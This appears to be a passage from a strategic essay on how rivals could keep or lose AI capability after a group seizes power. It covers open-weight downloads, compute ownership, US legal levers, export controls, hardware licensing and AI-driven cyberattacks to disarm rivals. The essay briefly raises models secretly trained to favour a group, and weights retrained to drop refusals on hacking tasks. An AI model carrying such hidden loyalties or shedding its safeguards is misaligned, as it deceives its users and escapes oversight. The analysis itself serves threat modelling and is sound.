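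Owning the weights frees a rival from other companies' rules. On one of Moonshot's own coding tests, which includes security tasks, Claude Fable 5 triggered a fallback response on 13 of 80 tasks and refused another, and ten tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguard against hacking. For someone defending a network against a hostile government, a slightly weaker model retrained to do every task could be more useful than a stronger one that refuses some of them.

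A single home computer can run only much smaller models. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory holds at most 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each, about one fifty-eighth as many as K3 has. Epoch AI estimates that home users lag the leading models by up to a year. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, that lag could limit them to tasks one-eighth as long as the leading models can handle.

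Even without an internet connection, such a model could translate broadcasts, summarise documents or help someone write and check a leaflet. That is useful to people under a hostile government, but it would not help them much against a state's hackers.

### What a group could do about downloads

Once others have copied published weights, the developer cannot recall them. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed in circulation. K3 is far bigger than LLaMA but still fits on one large hard drive, which a person can carry across a border.

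A group that had seized power in Washington could still make the weights harder to get. It could order Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish models, to delete the weights and hand over records of who had downloaded them. It could forbid American cloud companies to run them. Moonshot also publishes K3 on ModelScope, a Chinese site, so the group would have to block that too, or persuade Beijing to close it.

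The group might do the most damage by ordering the files altered but left up. It could replace a popular model with a version trained to favour the group, much like the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues imagine. Anyone with an older copy could detect the change by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. People who first downloaded the model after the seizure might have nothing to compare it with.

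The effect of these orders would depend on how many people had already saved a copy, which is probably far fewer than the number who use the model. Raymond found that many people responding to K3's release expected to use it through an online service because it was too large to run themselves. Those users would lose access as quickly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable. Organisations that rely on an open-weight model would need to store its files and the software that runs them before a crisis, and they would need hardware to run it on.

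### The American dispute over open weights

The accusations against Moonshot led to a wider argument about whether Washington should restrict open-weight models. On 22 July, the day Kratsios spoke, an association of 179 startups wrote to him and to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to defend access to foreign open-weight models. Many of the startups use these models because they cost less than the leading American ones.

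Two days later 25 companies and groups published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation among the signatories. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which they said would push development offshore and concentrate capability in a few providers. Within two weeks the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to AI Central.

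OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, did not sign at first, but OpenAI and Google reportedly joined within a day. Anthropic did not, and critics accused it of wanting restrictions for commercial reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, whether or not its developer published the weights.

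Some companies also had a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Palantir had just announced that it would build custom open-weight models with Nvidia for government agencies. These interests don't make the argument about concentration wrong, and that argument is close to the one Hadshar and Davidson make for keeping several projects. But neither the signatories nor Amodei was discussing who might need the weights after a coup.

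Washington then imposed the October sanctions over alleged theft, and in November it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Neither measure stops anyone from downloading published weights. Jensen Huang, the letter's most prominent advocate, who devoted his first post on X to it, stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

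Licensing model weights is still under discussion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether American courts would treat weights as protected speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Those protections would matter most against a head of state who seizes power gradually, because he could use an existing licensing office to stop publication without a new law. They would matter less against one who had taken the capital with drones, because he would have less reason to obey the courts.

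### Who supplies the next model

Published weights do not degrade, but they fall behind as other developers improve their models. A rival that relies on them therefore needs someone to keep publishing better ones. Few developers publish weights near the frontier, and most of those are Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Meta have not published the weights of their best models.

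The Chinese companies answer to Beijing, which has begun to build a way to control what they publish. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list, which would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The ministry also ordered companies to register exports of any of the 40 in the meantime, which it had never done with a draft before, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies must register before they license technology abroad, but it is less clear how the rules would treat a model that anyone can download for free.

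So the American group's strongest foreign opponent might also control the supply of new weights to everyone else resisting the group. Beijing could publish weights faster to make trouble for the group, or hold back the next model in exchange for a concession.

American policy is already making the next release less certain. Moonshot published K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, but it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if Moonshot lost access to foreign computing power entirely, and that K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. VOA reports that, under the November rule, some foreign data centres must get American permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving customers like Moonshot.

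If horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold during a six-month wait between releases and eightfold during a twelve-month wait. Just before each new release, users of the old model would be that much further behind their opponents, in addition to any lag the model had when it came out. Other developers would fill some of the gap unless the same chip shortage held them back.

A rival could try to improve K3. 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that Moonshot had published a technical report and three software tools it used in training. K3 can also supply some of the expertise. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising the low-level code that runs on its chips. With a few servers and some good engineers, a company could train K3 further on its own data and make it noticeably better at a narrow job.

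Pretraining a successor to K3 is harder than running it. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that even China's chip industry struggles to provide enough computing capacity for training, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether its domestic systems can sustain long training runs. A university or a medium-sized country would have far less capacity. It could keep K3 running for years, but it would have to wait for Moonshot to release a better base model, and Moonshot's schedule depends on data centres that Washington is trying to stop it from using.

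## Who controls the computers that AI runs on

Like Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies' data centres. They own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. After a seizure of power, a rival's ability to keep running its AI would depend on how many chips it had, who owned them and whose police could reach them.

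### Owners, tenants and territory

Epoch AI counts compute in H100 equivalents. It divides the number of simple 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the number that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Google owned about five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 would raise the Chinese share to about 8%.

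The developers of frontier AI use much less compute than these owners hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five largest American developers in December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents used | 90% range | Share of world total | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
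| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% | Its own data centres |

The shares are rough because they assume a world total of 20 million, the total implied by Epoch AI's figure for Google. The five developers together used about 31% of that total. Google and Meta use many of their other chips to choose which posts and ads people see, and cloud companies rent chips to many other customers.

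Some developers rent compute from direct competitors. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic rents chips from Google and also uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. These arrangements matter most if a company's chief executive tries to overpower the state. If OpenAI's chief executive tried it, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave could cut off most of his compute, provided they noticed in time. Google's chief executive would not depend on rented compute, and he could cut off part of Anthropic's supply. Epoch AI does not discuss coups, so these scenarios are inferred from who owns the machines.

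Most of the chips are also within reach of one government. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models. An earlier Epoch AI dataset, from May 2025, put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. That dataset counted clusters of chips instead of shipments, so the change in China's share may come partly from the difference in method.

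The 71% that five American companies own and the 72% on American soil are not all the same chips, since American companies also build data centres abroad. A foreign government could take control of those data centres much as the group could take control of the ones in the United States.

The largest sites would be easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, first, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. That is more than the city of San Diego draws on average, about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI works from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. By September 2026 it had located 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data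 centers*. A government with access to electricity companies' records could presumably find most of the rest.

### How many AI workers a share of compute buys

The number of AI workers that a group can field depends on its share of the world's compute and on how much work its AI gets out of each chip. Better algorithms let the same chips do more, so a developer that is ahead gets more from its hardware. If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year and the leader is *L* months ahead, then

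workforce = share of compute × *g*^(*L*/12)

One unit of workforce is the work that 1% of the world's compute can do with the followers' AI.

Suppose a company has 20% of the world's compute and a four-month lead, and efficiency triples every year. The leader gets 3^(4/12), or 1.44, times as much from each chip, so the company fields 29 units against 80 for everyone else. If one government instead controls 75% of compute and has the same lead, it fields 108 units against 25. At sixfold yearly gains the factor is 1.82, and the company and the government field 36 and 136 units. Both rates of improvement are assumptions, as are the 20% and the 75%. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's estimates:

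| Who controls the compute | Share | Workforce at threefold gains | Workforce at sixfold gains | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with what it used in late 2025 | 9% | 13 | 16 | 91 |
| Google, with everything it owned in late 2025 | 25% | 36 | 45 | 75 |
| The five American developers, with what they used | 31% | 45 | 56 | 69 |
| A government, with all compute in the United States | 72% | 104 | 131 | 28 |

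A group with a four-month lead needs about 41% of the world's compute to run more AI than everyone else combined if efficiency triples each year, or 36% if it grows sixfold. No company owns that much. OpenAI, with 9%, would need a lead of about 25 months at the threefold rate or 15 months at the sixfold rate. Both are longer than any lag Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models.

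A group that controlled the American government would not need better AI than its rivals. With equally good AI, it could still have 72 units against 28, and the 28 would be divided among dozens of countries, with about 10 in China. An executive who used his company's AI to overpower the state would therefore gain far more computing power than his company's chips gave him, if he could take control of data centres that belong to others.

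The model counts all the world's compute as available for AI workers, although most of it does other jobs and companies would lose revenue by switching it over. A government could force that change more easily than a loose collection of foreign companies could agree on it. H100 equivalents measure only raw computing power, but AI agents also need memory and fast connections between chips. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Whoever has the newest chips therefore probably has a larger share of the potential AI workforce than of raw computing power.

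The calculation's most important limitation is that it ignores the quality of each side's AI. If the leader's AI can find a way into a network and the followers' AI cannot, fifty more copies of the followers' AI may not help. A lead could be worth much more than a factor of 1.44 on the hardest tasks and nothing on easy ones.

### What a captured government could do at home

A group that controlled the American government could first try to use the Defense Production Act to claim chips that Microsoft or Amazon had rented to a rival developer, or to put itself at the front of the queue for new ones. The 1950 law lets the president make companies accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and fulfil them before other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. An executive who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

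The act no longer lets the president requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, and it has to renew most of the remaining provisions periodically. The draft law of 1948 goes further and lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. Congress had factories in mind, and it is unclear whether a data centre that runs AI would count.

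The best-known limit on a US president's power to take over private companies comes from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers stayed on and ran the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman this power, so he returned the mills.

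The steel companies won their case against Truman, but the government held their mills for about eight weeks, slightly longer than a frontier model typically stays in the lead. In that time, a group that had seized power could copy a rival's model weights, move the rival's chips to other work and dismiss its staff, and a court could not easily undo any of that. The ruling worked because Truman obeyed it. Companies could not count on people who had already seized power unlawfully to do the same, although a head of state who wanted to appear to act legally might obey for a while.

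These powers belong to the president, so an executive who had merely declared himself acting president would have to rely on force or find someone with a plausible claim to the presidency to sign the orders.

Electricity offers another way to control data centres. Under the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order temporary changes to the generation and delivery of power in an emergency. A group that had seized power might divert electricity from a rival's site to homes, with the reasonable-sounding claim that the grid was overloaded. A data centre that needs more power than San Diego cannot switch suppliers without being noticed. Some sites burn gas to generate part of their own electricity, but the government also regulates the pipelines that supply the gas.

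The group could also put pressure on chip suppliers. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a scandal over his links to an executive at a customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied it directly, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump was able to influence who ran the company without using an emergency law.

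The government is also a large customer, so it can cancel contracts, and procurement law lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers it regards as security risks. These measures would hurt a developer that sells mostly to the government and might frighten a rival's other customers, but they would not stop any chips from running.

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and state companies run the power grid. The courts answer to the Party, so a company could not expect to win a case like the one the steelmakers won.

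But a group that captured the Chinese state would control far less compute, about 10% of the world's total, and its AI would probably trail the American frontier. If the lag were seven months and AI made threefold gains each year, compute in the United States would supply an AI workforce 13.7 times as large as the group's. Rivals abroad would therefore be a much more serious threat to a group in Beijing than to one in Washington, at least by this measure.

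### Levers over rivals abroad

The American government has spent years limiting which foreigners can get advanced chips, and a group that captured it would inherit the rules and the officials who apply them. The newest rule, from November 2026, threatens Moonshot's supply of rented computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a small amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the data centre starts using them for such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

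The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. That would be enough for around 50 systems of the size Raymond estimates Kimi K3 needs. A small group of users could stay under the threshold, but a company serving millions could not.

BIS released the rule on 15 November, and it was due to take effect four days later. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. A group that had seized power could use the same procedure to extend the rule from Chinese companies to European ones, or to any government that refused to recognise the group.

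The legal authority for this is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also supported a bill to give it power over such services, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. BIS (2026) said when it announced the rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A foreign company could challenge the rule in an American court, but it would have little hope of winning if the group controlled the courts.

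Washington cannot switch off chips in Malaysia, so the rule works mainly by threatening to stop data centres that ignore it from buying more American chips. Pressure can work even before there is a rule. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern. A group that had seized power could put similar pressure on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run data centres for foreign governments and companies. Their engineers can close a customer's account from another country, even if local police are guarding the data centre.

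Under a 1977 law, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can also freeze foreign-owned property and forbid Americans to do business with the people he names. A group that held the presidency could use this law to order every American cloud company to stop serving a foreign rival. The law's exemption for information and informational materials might protect published model weights, but not the rented chips people run them on.

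ChinaTalk estimates that rented machines abroad supply about a fifth of China's compute, and about a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use to train the most advanced models. In its model, every tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five or six months. ChinaTalk warns that these figures are illustrative, and that a gap in compute would not necessarily produce an equal gap in capability, because followers can distill or steal models.

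The weak point of export controls is enforcement. The hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in China got there despite the controls, and Epoch AI found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion worth passing through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Smuggling would continue after a group seized power. The group might close some routes by threatening the governments that tolerate them, but foreign officials might also become less willing to help Washington.

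China has tried to escape this pressure by making its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers and wants the controls. The paper assumes that the American government is democratic, and a two-year lead would be far more dangerous to everyone else if a group then seized that government.

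### Chips with built-in restrictions

Export controls are much less effective once a chip has crossed the border, so several proposals would build restrictions into the chip itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious design. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second processor that sees everything going in and out of it. The second processor could check the chip's location, limit the computation used to train a model, or block large jobs unless the owner had a valid licence. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently.

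A chip's owner might have to install an update every three months, or the chip would stop working. Petrie and colleagues suggest that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments voting together could control the rules.

If Washington alone issued the licences, a group that seized power there could shut down rivals' chips worldwide within three months by letting their licences run out. Joint control by several governments would prevent the group from rewriting the rules. But if every update needed American approval, the group could still stop all the chips, perhaps including its own, by withholding it. Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement that would favour rivals, in which a leading developer installs its model on another country's restricted chips. That country could run the model but not copy it, and the developer could not take it back. A government that had accepted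 this arrangement before a coup would still have frontier AI afterwards.

Nobody has publicly shown that AI chips now in use contain anything of this kind. Petrie and colleagues call for research to begin as soon as possible and expect early versions to compromise on security. Some Nvidia chips already offer a starting point, since they can encrypt the data they are processing and prove which software they are running. Nvidia also sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can show which country a customer's chips are in. The company says its chips have no kill switch.

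Congress may soon require part of this through the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require some way of verifying whether exported chips have been diverted. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any one method would satisfy the act, from on-site inspections to a signal that the chip sends when it connects. In December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had approved adding the act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

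The act would locate chips but not disable them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of its sponsors, plans a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the location requirement, although an industry association that includes Nvidia had called that requirement potentially unworkable. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

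A group that knew where the chips were could still see which foreign data centres were growing, threaten the countries that hosted them, and tell which rivals had enough compute to be a problem. Foster's licence would also let it disable chips, but only those sold after the requirement took effect. Since the amount of compute sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, these chips could make up most of the world's supply within a year or so.

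### What other countries could withhold

American companies design most AI chips but rely on foreign companies to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A group that took power in the United States could seize TSMC's factory in Arizona, but nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, where workers join the processor to its memory. TSMC also depends on chip-printing machines from ASML in the Netherlands. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, though the American company Micron makes some. Japan supplies many of the chemicals used to make chips.

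China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

A group that seized power would need several governments to cooperate if it wanted to keep getting new chips. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all refused, American factories could not replace what they supply for years. But existing chips would keep working, so the embargo would weaken the group only gradually.

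A rough calculation suggests how slowly the American share of AI compute would fall. If the world's stock kept doubling every nine months, as sales of new compute have done, and every new chip went to a buyer outside the United States, the American share would fall from 72% to 36% in nine months. A group that held the American compute, with a four-month lead in AI and threefold yearly gains in efficiency, would stop outnumbering everyone else after about seven months, or after about five without the lead.

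Even this is optimistic for the rivals. Data centre operators outside the United States would have nine months to find buildings and electricity for new chips with about 3.6 times their current compute. TSMC would have to agree to make Nvidia's designs without Nvidia's permission, and buyers would need software to run the chips. An embargo would probably leave many chips unmade, so the American share would fall more slowly.

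The group could also retaliate. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and chip designers everywhere use American software. American export rules already cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. ChinaTalk notes that TSMC and Samsung began pausing some shipments to Chinese companies after the November rule, so Washington can affect what factories in Taiwan and South Korea sell. Taiwan would have another reason to be careful, because it depends on American help to deter a Chinese attack.

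A general breakdown in the chip trade would hurt some of the group's rivals more than the group. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supplies as the United States. China could cut off rare earths, but if the United States responded by cutting off foreign chips and memory, China would lose more computing power than the United States.

The countries that make the chips have more influence if they act early and selectively. They could refuse to ship new machines to the group while still supplying everyone else. They could also agree in advance which actions by an American government would trigger a refusal, because each country would face separate threats and offers after a seizure. ASML's engineers could carry out such an agreement just by no longer servicing the machines in the United States, which need regular maintenance.

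## Whether one holder could disable the others quickly

A chip embargo would take most of a year to weaken a group that had seized power in Washington, and the group could use that time to attack. If the group could disable its rivals' AI within days, the quality of their models and the number of chips they had would matter much less. Davidson thought this kind of sabotage might be a leader's biggest advantage.

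To disarm its rivals, the group would have to find every system they could use against it, hit those systems at nearly the same time, and keep them down until its own rule was secure. Suppose it attacks *n* rivals and each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever happens to the others. The chance of disabling all of them is *p*^*n*:

| Chance of success against each rival | 3 rivals | 10 rivals | 100 rivals |
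|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Real attacks on different rivals would not succeed or fail independently. If several rivals used the same cloud company or software, one flaw might let the group disable them all, but repairing it in time would protect them all. The group could also leave some rivals running. A university with two servers might not pose a serious threat, but one foreign government with a few hundred thousand chips could undo the whole effort.

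Attacking all the rivals at once probably means breaking into their systems beforehand and waiting, because some attacks take longer than others. If each of ten hidden intrusions has a 5% chance of being discovered before the chosen day, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be, and a warning could reach the other nine targets within hours.

An organisation with good backups can recover from a cyberattack by wiping its machines and restoring them, often within days or weeks. Kimi K3's weights fit on one hard drive, so a rival with a copy in a safe would only need to find working chips. Destroying the chips would disable rivals for longer, but it would usually take explosives or people inside the building, and everyone would notice.

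### How well AI breaks into networks

AISI's tests on simulated networks are the best public evidence on whether AI could carry out such attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a simulated company. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By May a newer version had finished in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also completed the attack on a second network, built around industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts.

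Both networks had weak defences, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped design it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The designers chose not to plant a route for an attacker. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the research section without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

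AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At those prices, a group could attack a thousand similar networks for less than half a million dollars.

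A frontier developer expecting an attack would be a harder target than Zero Energy, which had automatic protection against malicious software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's settings let the models skip the first stage of the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported a warning from the NCSC's Peter Haigh that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought that bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

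An attack that succeeded in all 23 completed runs could still fail against some rivals. If the true success rate were 88%, 23 straight successes would occur about one time in twenty, and the chance of disabling all ten rivals would be only 28%. The ten rivals would also have different networks, whereas all 23 runs attacked the same one.

AISI tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or longer, and the best models now complete nearly all of those. A four-month lead would let the leader complete tasks 1.4 times as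 long as its rivals could if the length doubles every eight months, or 1.8 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. That doesn't sound like enough of an advantage to disarm them.

But AI's ability to break into systems can jump suddenly even when the overall trend is smooth. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. In a few months its models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it. A group could attack while its own AI could defeat a common kind of defence and its rivals' AI could not. It would have to act quickly, because a rival might make the same jump a few months later.

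On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework's 2025 version reserves this level for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

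Outside tests confirm a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but the results are less clear for hardened targets. The security firm Irregular had models attack current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra solved 86 of all 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra's successes included browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In a separate assessment, Astra took 12 hours to develop a way for an ordinary user to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

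Attackers outside the laboratory are also using AI, and in late 2026 they targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI's part in an attack. Each of these attacks targeted a single institution, whereas a group trying to disarm its rivals would need many attacks to succeed on the same day.

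### What defenders gain

A group trying to disarm its rivals would need to find a gap in every important rival's defences, so a few well-defended rivals could make the plan fail. This weakens the usual advantage of an attacker, who needs to find only one gap.

The models that attack networks can also help to protect them. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in software. Software owners can repair these flaws if they learn about them before attackers do. AISI's staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test version of its research platform for flaws, and AISI says they fixed several, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. According to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, defenders can also use AI to detect intrusions and automate their response.

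No comparable test has set AI attackers against AI defenders. *When AI leaves the lab*, the British government's account of using frontier models in its own defence, cautions that tests in artificial environments show only a limited amount about real-world use. The same limit applies to tests of attacks.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects that if both sides can use comparable tools to find flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insiders, and operations that combine hacking with physical action. This would favour a group that had captured a government over its domestic rivals, because the group could threaten a rival's engineers or send officers into a data centre. It would have much less of this advantage over foreign rivals.

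Defenders would be weakest before a new model's release, while its developer can use it to search everyone's software for flaws and outsiders must look for the same flaws with weaker models. The NCSC wants organisations to find and repair flaws within hours instead of days, which few can do. It forecasts that there will almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. Frontier developers would probably keep pace, but a town council that downloaded an open-weight model probably would not.

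### Companies, foreign states and scattered users

A head of state may not need to hack companies in his own country, since officials can take over their data centres for him. An executive who did not yet control the police would have to rely more on his own AI to disable rival companies.

An executive could easily find his main rivals, since only a handful of American companies compete at the frontier and outsiders already know where most of their largest sites are. Attacking them would be harder because they have skilled security staff and AI that is normally only weeks behind his. They also share computers, so an attack on one cloud company could disable several developers at once, but if he rented from that company, he might disable his own AI as well. Keeping his rivals disabled would depend on how quickly he could turn a temporary outage into lasting control, for instance by having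 a friendly official occupy the buildings while the systems were off.

China is harder to disarm. American intelligence probably knows where its largest data centres are, but may know much less about the models running inside them. The Chinese government can disconnect its most sensitive systems from the internet, and its technicians can repair damage without the group's police interfering. An attack that exploited a seven-month lead could still do great harm, and the group could cut off the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Keeping the data centres inside China offline would mean repeatedly breaking into the networks of a state that now expected attacks. Bombing them would work better, but China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

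Scattered users of open-weight models are hard to find, because nobody has a complete list of who copied the files. Once found, they are easier to break into than a frontier developer. Most small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and in this they are more like Zero Energy. Even the best open-weight models are several months behind the frontier at hacking, so they would not fully make up for the lack of monitoring.

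Suppose 10,000 organisations each had 16 H200 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, and the group found and disabled the chips at 90% of them. The remaining thousand organisations would have 16,000 chips between them, about a thousandth of the compute in the United States. They could still use AI against the group, but the group might not care. They would matter more if they supplied AI to someone with an army or a large following, and the group might not find out in time.

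### The Gulf War and the atomic monopoly

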